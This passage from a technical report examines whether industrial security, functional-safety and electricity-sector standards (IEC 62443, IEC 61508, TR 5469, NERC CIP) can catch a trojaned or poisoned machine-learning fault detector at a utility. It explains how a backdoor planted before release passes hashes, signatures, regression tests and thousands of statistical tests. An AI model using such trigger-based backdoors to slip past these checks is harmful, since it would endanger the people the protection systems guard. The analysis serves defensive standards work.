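If an intruder at the utility alters the weights, they no longer match the released version and the integrity check correctly fails. But if somebody poisoned the training data before release, the trojan is already in the released weights and the check passes. Model-signing schemes have the same limit, because a signature adds only proof that the file came from the vendor, and a poisoned model can come from the vendor too.

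The draft's integrity requirements for software and stored information are the same at security level 4 as at level 3, although level 4 is meant for attackers with sophisticated means and extended resources, who might get into a vendor's training process. Both requirements compare the file with the released version, so moving to level 4 does not help detect a model that was tampered with during training.

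The recovery requirements could help a trojan survive. Components must support backups, restoration to a known secure state and a reset to a supplier-defined state. After a suspicious missed fault, the utility's engineers might restore the feeder model from a verified backup that also contains the trojan. The draft also requires outputs to move to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation, but this would not protect the feeder because a report of "no fault" looks like normal operation.

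Change control has a related weakness. Someone at the utility reviews and approves the retrained model before it goes into service. The reviewer would probably see a new version number, the vendor's signature and good results on trigger-free recordings, and could reasonably approve the model on that evidence.

The problem may extend to the definition of security. *IEC TC 65* (Belliardi, 2026), a presentation by the secretary of the responsible IEC committee, quotes a new edition of Part 1-1 that is still in development. The edition defines security as freedom from unauthorised access and from "unauthorized or accidental change, destruction or loss". The feeder model was already compromised when it arrived, so from the utility's point of view nobody changed it without authorisation.

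The standards' general wording covers model weights, and it can cover training data if someone adds the data to the list of items to be checked. A model corrupted before release still passes an integrity check. Systems under NIST's low baseline might not have such a check, because the integrity control, SI-7, applies only from the moderate baseline up.

### The case for applying general standards to AI

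Bezombes and colleagues were more optimistic about the general standards. They argued that AI is essentially software, so measures that protect software can also protect AI. Existing standards already cover data poisoning as a form of data manipulation. In their view, the standards mainly lack guidance that explains this connection, and standards bodies could publish that guidance separately or add it to the next edition.

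ISA, which helps write IEC 62443, takes a similar position. *ISA's New Position Paper Offers Stance on Industrial AI*, a summary by ISA's cybersecurity alliance (ISAGCA), describes the series as a "flexible, comprehensive foundation" for securing AI in industrial control systems. In the November 2025 paper itself, ISA also calls for controls from the start against drift, bias and adversarial manipulation.

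There is a good practical case for extending existing cybersecurity standards to AI instead of writing separate rules. Utilities already employ people who know these standards, and separate rules would add paperwork and might contradict them. For inventories, a page of instructions for listing each model, its version, its training datasets and any pre-trained component would be enough to close most of the gap. Guidance on access control could include training data and labelling tools among the assets to protect, but it would not bind the publisher of a public dataset.

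Guidance would help much less with malicious code, because better instructions do not enable antivirus software to recognise a trojan.

As an integrity control, a hash protects only against changes made after someone records it. Guidance could therefore have the vendor and the utility hash training data as soon as it arrives and keep the hashes where an intruder cannot alter them. The benefit depends on how the feeder model became corrupted.

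| What happened | Hash of the released weights | Hash of the training data, recorded on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaced the weights at the utility | Detects it | Does not apply |
| An intruder edited stored recordings before training | Misses it | Detects it |
| A vendor employee changed the training code | Misses it | Misses it |
| A publisher supplied a poisoned dataset | Misses it | Misses it |
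| The pre-trained component already had a trojan | Misses it | Misses it |
| Someone falsified a sensor before retraining | Misses it | Misses it |

So the argument that poisoning is just data manipulation works when someone tampers with data that the utility or vendor already holds, but it is much weaker when the data or component was already compromised when it arrived. A quality check might still catch crude cases. Bezombes and colleagues recommend ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, for this purpose, and a good check of labels might have found the attack recordings that Ozbek and colleagues mixed into "normal" data. A faint trigger on correctly labelled recordings, like the one Jean and Kuniyilh used, would be much harder to find.

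Bezombes and colleagues also acknowledge that the traceability of data and AI components remains "largely unaddressed" in standards, and that the opacity of some models may hinder ordinary quality assurance. They accept that measures such as precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real events a model catches) are better at revealing massive attacks than specific ones. They are especially worried about models that learn continuously, because checking the quality of incoming data in real time is very difficult. The feeder model's yearly schedule gives engineers time to check the data.

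SP 800-53 partly addresses traceability. Its control SR-4 requires an organisation to document and maintain the provenance of chosen systems, components and associated data, which is broad enough to include training data. But NIST left SR-4 out of all three baselines, so it applies only if an organisation chooses to add it. Even an accurate record of a dataset's origin would not show whether its publisher had poisoned it.

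### Changes since 2023

Some of the guidance that Bezombes and colleagues asked for now exists or is in preparation, including NIST overlays that adapt SP 800-53 to AI. Experiments by Souly and colleagues have made their argument harder to defend in one respect. A few hundred documents were enough to poison a large language model, so checking a sample of the data gives weak protection to any utility product built on one. The result may not carry over to fault detectors.

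IEC 62443 has moved more slowly. The CENELEC draft for Part 4-2 is much more specific than older wording about how an evaluator should judge each requirement. It includes acceptance criteria for each security level and lists of evidence, which make compliance easier to check. However, its clauses on malicious code, integrity, input validation, updates and inventory do not mention models, weights or training data, so the added detail does not make the trojan in the feeder model any easier to detect.

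Part 1-6, published in December 2025, explains how to apply the series to the industrial internet of things, meaning control equipment with widespread network connections, often to cloud services. IEC acknowledges in it that much of the series was written before such equipment was common. Its section headings, definitions and discussion of how new equipment changes a plant's architecture do not mention machine learning, although the document was an obvious place to cover it. Part 1-6 is also a provisional type of document, which IEC withdraws automatically after four years.

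Part 1-6 could still be useful where a function runs on an outside company's computers. It says the owner should secure the connection and that "the functionality provided by the service has to be authenticated" too. It links this to trustworthiness, the ability to verify, at the start and continuously afterwards, that a service has the expected properties. If the feeder model ran in the vendor's cloud, the utility could take this as a reason to keep testing the model's answers after installation. But Part 1-6 also notes that the rest of the series does not yet discuss trustworthiness, and a trojaned model would still pass tests that did not include the trigger.

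Belliardi lists further new editions of Parts 1-1, 2-1, 2-4, 3-3, 4-1 and 4-2 in progress, so the committee could add machine learning to the requirements for owners, service providers and suppliers. None of the titles refers to AI, though the drafts might still cover it. The committee also has a temporary group on AI in industrial automation, which had 22 members in March 2026, compared with 185 in the working group that writes IEC 62443.

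Belliardi, who stresses that the opinions are his own, thinks the existing approach does not fit machine learning well. Engineers usually fix a security flaw by patching one component, but a faulty model may need retraining on new data. It may be impossible to reproduce incidents or carry out audits, and many components come from third parties that nobody has fully vetted. He still expects manufacturers that use AI to meet the current standards, and wants new ones for areas including tests, evaluations and audit logs. He thinks security standards for manufacturing systems that rely heavily on AI are more urgent and further behind than the corresponding functional-safety standards.

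## Functional-safety standards

A functional-safety assessment starts with an injury, a fire or a spill and works back to the device that should prevent it, whereas a security assessment starts with an attacker. The basic standard is IEC 61508, which covers protective devices with electrical, electronic or programmable parts in any industry. Committees for particular industries write their own versions, such as IEC 61511 for refineries, chemical works and similar plants.

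### From hazard to safety integrity level

Suppose a storm brings one of the utility's feeders down across a road. Under IEC 61508, the utility should already have considered this in a hazard and risk analysis, which lists what can go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it could do. The utility then reduces each risk until it is tolerable. Ideally it removes the hazard by design, for example by burying the cable. If it can't, it adds protective devices, which are the subject of functional safety. It relies on warnings only as a last resort.

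A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when one particular hazardous event occurs. For the fallen feeder, the function has to detect the fault and cut the power quickly. The more the utility depends on it, the higher the SIL it needs. For functions that rarely have to act, IEC 61508 sets these limits:

| SIL | Permitted chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
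| 2 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

If the utility used the feeder model for this job, even a clean version that missed 4% of real faults could support SIL 1 at most.

IEC 61511 applies the same four levels to safety instrumented systems. These systems combine sensors, a small computer and valves or breakers, and plants normally keep them separate from ordinary control. On a water tank, such a system might use its own float switch to close the inlet when the water gets too high.

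### Random and systematic failure

IEC 61508 classes the failure of a corroded relay contact as a random failure. Nobody can predict when a particular contact will fail, but engineers can estimate how often contacts fail and compare that rate with the limits in the table.

Software doesn't corrode, but if a programmer types in the wrong current limit, every copy of the program will miss the same faults. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure, meaning one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" (quoted in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, 2024). Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or similar factors can remove it. Because no catalogue lists failure rates for human mistakes, the standard instead prescribes working methods, such as design reviews, coding rules and tests, and makes them stricter at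 higher SILs.

A trojan fits this definition well, because the trigger makes the feeder model miss the targeted fault and only changing the model can fix the problem. An assessor could therefore treat the trojan as a systematic failure. However, the prescribed methods are meant to catch honest mistakes. A reviewer compares a document describing what the engineers built with one describing what they intended to build, and neither includes the attacker's intention.

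### Malicious action and AI in IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010), which replaced the 1998 text, deals with attackers mainly in the hazard analysis. The analysis has to cover any reasonably foreseeable malevolent or unauthorised action, and if it finds any, the standard recommends a study of the threats. IEC 61511 is stricter because it has required a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system since 2016, including deliberate attacks on its software. Neither standard deals with training data, so only their general wording applies to a poisoned model.

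The 2010 edition has very little on AI. Its software tables list AI as a technique for correcting faults while a system is running, and mark it as not recommended for SIL 2 and above.

A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. The safety specialist Peter Ladkin reported in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (2022) that national committees had received a draft for comment in October 2022. A draft for vote followed in 2025. According to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, voting on the final text of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

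The new edition clarifies how the standard applies to AI and security, but Genorma lists few new duties. The related requirements cover only the hazard and risk analysis, and the standard refers to outside guidance for the rest. The series still has no binding requirements on malevolent action beyond that phase. The 2025 draft published by BSI, the British standards body, also excluded the precautions needed to stop unauthorised people from impairing a safety system.

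Part 3, on software, changes more. Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* lists new requirements for offline support tools and regression testing, and a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems. An assessor might count the software that trains a model as an offline support tool, which would bring part of the vendor's training process under the standard. Regression testing, which repeats earlier tests after a change, would help detect accidental damage to the feeder model from the yearly retraining. But a trojaned model would pass those tests again because they do not include the trigger.

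### Documents that link safety and security

The new edition refers engineers to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family for security, and to IEC TR 63069 for coordinating safety and security. Under this 2019 technical report, security measures should protect the safety functions, safety measures should not weaken security, and neither should obstruct the other. Safety engineers can then design their system assuming it sits in a "security environment" with suitable protection.

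The machinery standard IEC 62061, reissued in consolidated form in March (IEC, 2026), similarly leaves security measures to IEC TR 63074, a report that IEC turned into a technical specification in 2023. The specification helps machine builders identify the parts of IEC 62443 that matter for safety controls, such as protection against someone altering a speed limit.

Splitting the work this way is sensible for ordinary software, because few people are expert in both fields, but it works badly for the feeder model. The safety engineer assumes that the security team has protected the model. The security team checks the vendor's signature and the hash, which do not reveal a trojan planted before release. Both teams can therefore follow their documents and approve a trojaned model in good faith. The linking documents, like the standards they connect, cover this attack only in general terms.

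### TR 5469 and the role of the model

ISO and IEC published TR 5469, their technical report on AI and functional safety, in January 2024. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report offers guidance and imposes no requirements. It notes that mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some forbid its use.

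TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. A model can perform the safety function itself, as when the feeder model opens a switch. A conventional safety function can protect equipment that a model controls. Engineers can also use AI to design a safety function. An inspector looking for models in the substation could easily overlook this third use, because a poisoned design tool could suggest a bad setting for a relay that contains no AI.

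The report then sorts applications by how closely the model is involved in safety. The examples here are for the utility.

| Usage level | Role of the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make automatic decisions | The feeder model opens a switch after a fault |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, unable to make automatic decisions | A model checks the health of a relay's electronics |
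| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, with or without automatic decisions in the resulting function | A tool proposes relay settings |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A model schedules loads, which changes how often a relay must trip |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A billing model runs on a separate computer |

The report also defines three technology classes. In Class I, existing functional-safety standards are enough to develop and review the technology. In Class II, they are enough only when combined with extra methods. In Class III, no known methods are enough. The classes apply to parts of a system, so the program library that runs a neural network can be Class I while the network itself is Class II or III. In one of the report's examples, a warehouse robot uses a neural network to decide when to make a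 protective stop, and the network is at level A1, in Class II.

For Class III technology, TR 5469 has no suitable set of methods at any level from A1 to C. At level D, any class is acceptable because the model cannot affect safety. Models that keep learning while in use are also limited to level D. The vendor trains the feeder model offline, so it could still qualify for a higher level, and each yearly retraining would count as a modification to assess.

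The third edition of IEC 61508 is set to give these classes more weight. Under BSI's 2025 draft, the standard applies directly to Class I algorithms, and to Class II algorithms together with the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440.

The classes depend on the methods available for checking a technology, so in practice the feeder model would probably be Class II whether or not it contained a trojan. A strict assessor could argue that a network trained elsewhere belongs in Class III if no known method can show it is free of trojans, at least where attack is a realistic hazard. That reading would keep most purchased neural networks out of safety functions, which the drafters do not appear to have intended, since their own examples put deep neural networks in Class II.

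### Data and attack in TR 5469

In ordinary safety software, engineers write a specification and then test the program against it. TR 5469 points out that in machine learning the choice of training data replaces the written specification of behaviour. Poisoning is therefore more serious than a typical data error, because whoever alters the training data alters the specification. The change is also hard to find, because reviewers have no separate statement of each behaviour to check.

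The report suggests linking the data to the hazard analysis. For the feeder model, the utility would check that the data includes every dangerous kind of fault it has identified, that the test data covers realistic variations of each, that there is enough data, and that small changes to a recording do not change the model's answer. The report includes in this last check making sure that training and test data are free of malicious modification, which involves reviewing the credibility of the data source and collection process. It recommends keeping the data under configuration control, with records of provenance, access rights and quality.

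TR 5469 separates inputs that break the software, such as those that overflow a memory buffer, from inputs that make a model give a wrong answer while the software works normally. IEC 62443 and ISO/IEC 27001 can deal with the first kind, but TR 5469 considers existing standards insufficient for the second. Most of its discussion of attacks concerns evasion, with a short paragraph on malicious training data, which it calls "model poisoning" instead of the usual "data poisoning".

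The most relevant passage concerns companies that rent outside computers to train a model. According to the report, an attacker can design poisoning to get past the company's own tests, so that the network behaves correctly on normal data and the problem stays dormant. This is a trojan, although the passage does not use that term. The report suggests pruning the network, which means removing artificial neurons that clean inputs hardly activate, and then retraining it lightly on data the company has kept safe. Pruning is one of several trojan defences with uncertain results.

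TR 5469 therefore names the attack, but it does not reach the highest coverage grade because it imposes no requirement and sets no pass mark for the data review or the pruning. A note also limits its scope to keeping a system safe when an AI-specific threat is present, and leaves controlling the threat itself to others.

An annex to TR 5469 assesses how well each software method in IEC 61508 applies to AI. Many, such as simulation and change records, apply without change. Others, such as test coverage, fit the code around the model but not the model itself. IEC 61508 lists tests that run every statement and every branch of a program. The annex notes that deep networks typically have no branching statements. A single recording could therefore run all of the feeder model's code, and the vendor could report 100% coverage without having tested any triggers.

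### Ladkin's criticism

In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) argues that TR 5469 rests on too narrow a picture of AI. In the report's architecture, as he reads it, a conventional algorithm makes a prediction by querying the model, an "oracle" that stores knowledge. He compares this with adaptive control. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 whose neural network helped the pilot control the aircraft after damage to its control surfaces. Such a network is part of the controller and helps produce commands for the aircraft's moving parts, so its errors can cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that the report's architecture does not fit such systems and that their safety remains unaddressed.

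The published text addresses part of Ladkin's criticism. The passage he quotes pairs a model with an algorithm that draws inferences from it. The published version instead pairs a model with parameters learned in training, which is closer to how a neural network works. It also includes a note that the report's main diagram omits feedback loops. But Ladkin seems to be right on his central point. The report mostly confines controllers that learn during operation to level D, where they cannot affect safety. It therefore gives the least guidance on models that learn from live sensor data, which an attacker at a remote pumping station could poison continuously.

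Ladkin also points out that courts and other outside bodies treat IEC documents as a guide to good professional practice, whether or not the text is binding. A vendor that ignored the warning about dormant poisoning might therefore have to explain why after an accident.

### The TS 22440 series

ISO and IEC are now turning the report into a three-part series of technical specifications. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for the same three uses of AI and is meant to be applied together with the relevant functional-safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives worked examples. A joint working group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing the series, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*.

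Part 1 became an official project in May 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1*. Part 3 has reached the committee stage, and *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, an entry from the Serbian standards body ISS, lists 11 April 2026 as the end of the ballot and comment period. If the new edition of IEC 61508 comes out before Part 1 is ready, a company with a Class II model could find that the edition depends on requirements that do not yet exist.

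The scopes of Parts 2 and 3 include "general considerations" on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The scope of Part 1 covers risk factors, methods and architectures but does not mention security. The committee could still add a data check or a trojan test to the requirements. If it leaves security to the guidance and examples, the series would at most mention the threat, and assessors would have no requirement to enforce.

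Part 1 could matter even to companies that have not promised to follow it. In a 2024 presentation, ISA said it expected certification bodies to "require" such documents in practice. It also set out a route from TR 5469 through TS 22440 to a European harmonised standard. Industry uses IEC 61508 widely, but it is not harmonised under any EU directive, as Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) notes.

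### What 3,000 successful tests prove

Suppose the utility tests the feeder model on 3,000 independent recordings of real faults and it detects all of them. If p is the chance that the model misses a fault, the chance of a perfect result in N tests is (1 − p)^N. The largest p that would still produce a perfect result 5% of the time gives the usual 95% upper bound:

```
(1 − p)^N = 0.05
        p ≈ 3/N
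        p ≈ 0.001    for N = 3,000
```

The utility can therefore be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than about one fault in 1,000, which is the limit for SIL 3. The arithmetic is sound, but an assessor would not award SIL 3 on this evidence alone, and Ladkin describes statistical evaluation of safety software as controversial.

Now suppose the model contains a trojan whose trigger occurs by chance in one recording in a billion. The probability that the trigger turns up at least once in the tests is:

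```
1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^3,000 ≈ 0.000003
```

The tests would reveal the trojan about three times in a million, but the model misses the fault every time an attacker supplies the trigger.

An attacker who chooses some of the readings the model receives in use breaks the assumption that the test recordings come from the same distribution as those readings. Running many independent tests does not restore that assumption. TR 5469 calls the similarity between test data and production data a key assumption, but it is discussing statistics in general, not attacks.

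The bound of 0.001 holds as long as nobody uses the trigger. If an attacker adds the trigger to a share *a* of real faults, the model's chance of missing a fault rises to roughly *a*. The tests cannot estimate *a*, because it depends on the attacker's access and plans. If a saboteur brings down a line and sends the trigger at the same moment, *a* equals 1 for the fault he wants the model to miss.

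More testing helps very little. Testers would need about three billion recordings, or 95 years' worth at one per second, for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once. The report suggests adding extra examples of rare but dangerous events to the data. That works for ice storms but not for a pattern that only the attacker knows. The original 3,000 tests would have a 95% chance of including the trigger if the network itself produced it in one recording in 1,000.

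A long record of trouble-free service has the same weakness. IEC 61508 allows engineers to argue that a component is "proven in use", and Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists a revised annex on such arguments, with new explanations and examples.

### A conventional safety function around the model

Since tests cannot rule out a trojan, the safest course is to design the system so that people's safety does not depend on the model's output. TR 5469 describes several ways to do this. A monitor can watch the model and switch to a simple conventional backup if something looks wrong. A limiter, sometimes called a safety cage, can restrict the model's output to a range that engineers have judged safe. The system can also combine the outputs of several models by voting.

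On the utility's feeder, the conventional function could be an overcurrent relay, which opens the breaker when the current passes a fixed limit, regardless of the model's output. If the trojan keeps the model from reporting a short circuit, the relay still trips, even if nobody has found or suspected the trojan. The relay's chance of failure depends on its own parts and settings, which engineers know how to assess, and it protects equally well against poisoning, evasion and ordinary model error.

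But the protection has to be independent. In the water-tank attacks that Kravchik and colleagues simulated, a limiter that relied on the falsified level reading would have let the pump run, while a separate float switch would have stopped it. The model must also be unable to change the limiter's settings.

Voting is weaker against trojans than against ordinary faults. Models from three vendors could all contain the same trojan if the vendors started from the same pre-trained component or public dataset. TR 5469 recommends diversity in training data as well as in teams and hardware. To apply this recommendation, the utility would need to know where each vendor's data came from. Monitors that look for unusual inputs may also be unreliable here, since anomaly detectors performed poorly in the study by Chen and colleagues.

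Even an independent relay does not cover several kinds of harm. For example, a fallen power line on dry asphalt may draw too little current to trip the relay. Such faults are one reason to buy a model, which may be the only automatic protection against them. Engineers would have little need for the model if they could write a simple rule that caught every dangerous fault. TR 5469 describes a similar problem with limiters: if the limits are too tight, the system behaves like the limiter and loses the benefit of the model.

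An attacker can also do damage without crossing any limit. The trojaned forecasts in the same study mostly cost money, so a voltage limiter would rarely have been triggered.

In critical infrastructure, the safe state can itself cause harm. TR 5469 gives power-off as an example of a fail-safe action, and a machine is usually safe when it stops, but a hospital without electricity is in danger. An attacker who wants a blackout could use a trojan that reports false faults. Under IEC 61508, harm means injury or damage to property or the environment, so an interrupted service matters only if the hazard analysis links it to one of these. The utility would therefore have to include the hospital in its analysis from the start.

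The model can also make the protection fail more often by making the network need it more often. If a relay fails once in 1,000 demands and the network needs it once a year, the feeder will go unprotected about once in 1,000 years. If a trojaned scheduling model overloaded the feeder every day, the same relay would fail about once every three years. Operators would surely notice daily trips, but they might attribute a smaller increase to bad weather. This indirect influence puts a model at level C and is a good reason not to assign level D just because a relay is present.

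A conventional safety function is still the utility's best protection, because it limits the worst physical harm even if no one can inspect the model. The sector's regulator should decide whether the model may ever replace the relay.

### Road vehicles as a comparison

Carmakers have moved faster than the process industries. In late 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on the safety of AI in road vehicles. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), it works together with two older standards. ISO 26262, the automotive counterpart of IEC 61508, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun.

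Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers derive safety requirements for the AI system itself. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), their sources include the vehicle's safety requirements, a definition of the inputs the system will meet, and shortcomings found in operation. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) reports that the quality and provenance of training data also become part of the safety argument. This gives data a more formal role than it has in the new IEC 61508, which covers data-driven systems in an annex of guidance.

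A carmaker would therefore have to show an assessor where its training data came from, which IEC 61508 does not require of the feeder model's vendor. The carmaker also has to show that the system behaves safely across a representative range of real conditions. This evidence has the same weakness as the 3,000 tests, because an attacker would choose a trigger that drivers almost never encounter.

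## Sector rules for electricity, nuclear power, medicine and aviation

IEC 62443 and IEC 61508 bind a company mainly when a contract or a regulator adopts them. Regulators in electricity, nuclear power, medicine and aviation can enforce their rules by fining an operator or keeping a product off the market. Of the four sectors, electricity has the most detailed security rules, which apply to the North American grid.

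### Who must follow the CIP standards

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover the bulk power system, meaning the large generators and high-voltage lines that supply local networks. Congress put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in charge of that system's reliability in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Cybersecurity*. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) proposes standards, and FERC approves them or sends them back. Penalties vary with the risk a violation creates, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Staff Provides Lessons Learned from Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard Audits*. The law allows more than $1 million per violation per day.

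The CIP standards don't cover the feeder model. They apply to the bulk system, which generally starts at 100 kilovolts (kV) and excludes local distribution, and feeders run at much lower voltages. There are a few exceptions, such as automatic schemes that can disconnect 300 megawatts or more of customer load, but they don't include a fault detector on a handful of feeders. If a trojan in the detector left a live line lying across a road, the utility would not have violated any CIP standard. State regulators oversee distribution networks, and their rules differ.

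To see what the CIP standards would do, suppose the vendor also sells a version for transmission lines. It has the same trojan and can open a circuit breaker at a large substation.

### Asset categorisation

Under CIP-002, the utility first decides whether the computer running the model is covered. It is covered if its failure or misuse could, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs. Having a backup doesn't exempt it. The computer running the transmission version is covered because a missed fault on a high-voltage line does damage in seconds.

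The utility then rates the system as high, medium or low impact. The high rating is mostly for large control centres. The version of CIP-002 that FERC's auditors applied in 2026 uses a points system for substations between 200 and 499 kV. Each line counts for 700 points if it runs below 300 kV and 1,300 above that. A substation connected to at least three others is medium impact if its lines total more than 3,000 points.

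```
three 345 kV lines:  3 × 1,300 = 3,900   medium impact
three 230 kV lines:  3 ×   700 = 2,100   low impact
```

Two substations running the same trojaned model can therefore be subject to very different rules. Most of the requirements described below apply only to medium- and high-impact systems. At a low-impact site, the utility mainly has to train staff, control physical and network access, plan for incidents, and guard against malware on laptops and memory sticks.

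In March, FERC (2026) approved CIP-003-11, a stricter standard for low-impact sites. According to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*, it adds intrusion detection and protection for remote users' passwords. Both measures make it harder to break into a substation, but neither involves inspecting a model that the utility installs itself.

The low-impact category is also growing. According to NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), a review of whether the standards keep up with new risks, most of the technology that runs generation and transmission now falls outside the medium- and high-impact rules. A large part of the reason is wind and solar plants, which are small but important as a group.

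### Forecasts and advice

The 15-minute test leaves out many of the models that grid companies use. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning for forecasting and for giving operators recommendations in real time. A model that forecasts tomorrow's demand would, if compromised, cause harm over hours, so it normally doesn't meet the test and falls outside CIP. The attack on solar forecasts that Chen and colleagues simulated would also cause harm slowly.

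A model that gives operators advice in real time is harder to classify. The definition is based on the effect of misuse and has no exemption for tools that act only through a human. If operators routinely act on a recommendation within minutes, the better reading is that the tool is in scope, although a utility could argue that the model only informs the operator's decision. An auditor would have to know how much operators rely on the model, which an inventory of computers would not show.

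The rules that apply to a program can depend more on where it runs than on what it does. A forecasting program on the same protected network as a medium-impact control system is subject to most of the same rules as that system, because an intruder could use the program to reach it. The same program may be subject to none of those rules if it runs in a vendor's cloud. The consultancy Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* acknowledges that some AI tools outside formal CIP scope will still carry operational risk, and advises utilities to list them anyway.

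### Malicious code, verification and retraining

At the 345 kV substation, CIP-007 requires the utility to use a method of its choice, such as antivirus software or a list of permitted programs, to deter, detect or prevent malicious code. An auditor checks that the method exists and that the utility deals with anything it detects and keeps any virus signatures up to date. The transmission version of the model passes, as the feeder model did under IEC 62443, and the utility itself adds it to the list of permitted programs.

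CIP-010 covers system changes. It requires the utility to record a baseline of each system's operating system, installed software and version numbers, open network ports and security patches, and to have any departure from that baseline approved. Before installing new software, the utility must also confirm who supplied it and that nobody has altered it, if the supplier offers a way to do so. A trojaned model that comes from the real vendor with a valid signature passes both of these checks.

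This verification duty covers operating systems, commercial and open-source software, and patches, but not custom software, which the baseline lists separately. A vendor that fine-tunes a model on one utility's measurements has arguably made custom software. The utility would then have to approve the change, but CIP-010 would not require it to verify the file.

If the vendor delivers the yearly retrained model under a new version number, CIP-010 requires the utility to work out which security controls the change could affect, such as ports, passwords and logging, and to check afterwards that they still work. High-impact systems also need a test before installation, to protect the security controls and avoid disruption. CIP-010 does not require a test of whether the model still finds faults.

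An update that changes only a model's weights may not get a new version number. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy, describes how a vendor's update can change the recommendation an operator sees without changing the baseline, so the change never enters the approval process. Its post suggests that utilities consider tracking models and data sources, among other things, but a utility can comply without doing so.

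FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 modified versions of these standards in March so that utilities can use virtual machines, which are software imitations of separate computers. The modified standards take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The most significant changes are in CIP-007 and CIP-010, according to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), and utilities will have to identify and track virtual machines alongside physical ones. That would include the machine running the fault detector, but not the detector's weights or the recordings used to train it.

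### Supply-chain risk management

CIP-013 comes closest to the vendor's training process. A utility with medium- or high-impact systems needs a plan for assessing the risks of buying equipment and software. The plan must include procurement processes covering six matters:

- notice of security incidents that the vendor identifies
- a coordinated response to those incidents
- notice when a vendor's employee should lose access
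- disclosure of known vulnerabilities
- verification of software and patches
- control of the vendor's remote access

The general duty to assess risk is broad enough to cover poisoned training data or a trojaned component. But none of the six matters deals with how a vendor made its product, and a plan that never mentions training data can pass an audit. The vulnerability clause might help after the fact, because a well-drafted contract would require the vendor to tell the utility if it learned that a public dataset it had used was poisoned.

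Auditors review the utility's plan and check whether the utility follows it. The standard excludes contract terms and the vendor's performance under the contract from the audit. It also does not require a utility to renegotiate existing contracts. So a utility could ask a vendor for a list of training datasets, accept a refusal and still comply.

Small utilities may not ask vendors about training data. When a vendor delivers AI-based outage software to a mid-sized cooperative, often nobody checks whether the vendor trained the model on validated data, according to T&D World's *7 AI Threats Utilities and Co-ops Are Not Ready For*. The source is a trade-press blog post, not a survey, but its claim fits the general picture. Such cooperatives mostly run distribution networks, so CIP-013 would seldom apply to them.

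FERC has already ordered NERC to strengthen the supply-chain rules and extend them to certain other equipment on the same networks, and gave it 18 months from the order's effective date to submit changes. This revision would be a convenient time to add training data and pre-trained components to what utilities must cover. The addition would take only a few lines, and an auditor could check whether a utility had a list of these items.

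### NERC's white paper and risk survey

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations. It imposes no duties, and it discusses threats to machine learning but leaves supply-chain matters out of scope. It therefore doesn't cover public datasets, downloaded components or the vendor's own staff, which are the ways into the transmission version that the utility is least able to watch.

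In July 2025, NERC named data poisoning more plainly, though only in a questionnaire. *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* (2025), a list of risks for industry to rank, includes "maliciously poisoned AI training inputs" that could destabilise the grid for early adopters. In its example, a poisoned dataset makes an automatic voltage system switch the tap changers on several transformers back and forth. Tap changers adjust a transformer's output voltage, so the switching causes voltage swings that force the operator to cut off customers.

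Under "supply chain", the same list describes a related danger in which an attacker plants malware in control-room software and the maker's signed update carries it to utilities. A trojaned model could arrive the same way, but it would contain no malware to find afterwards.

Industry did not consider attacks on AI urgent. *CIP Roadmap*, a presentation by a NERC manager, reports that they came 18th in NERC's survey and supply chain came first (Buchanan, 2026). The ranking is fairly weak evidence about the lower places, since NERC received only 88 responses and 43 of them indicated fatigue with the number of risks.

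### The CIP Roadmap's score for AI

The final roadmap, from January 2026, ranked the targeting of AI 21st out of 22 risks, above only "regulatory lag". NERC scored each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood, impact and existing mitigation, and combined the three scores.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Mitigation | Computed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 4 | 4.67 | 2.57 | 10.3 |
| Insufficient low-impact security | 3.75 | 3.33 | 2.29 | 7.4 |
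| Targeting of AI tools | 2.25 | 3.33 | 2.29 | 4.5 |

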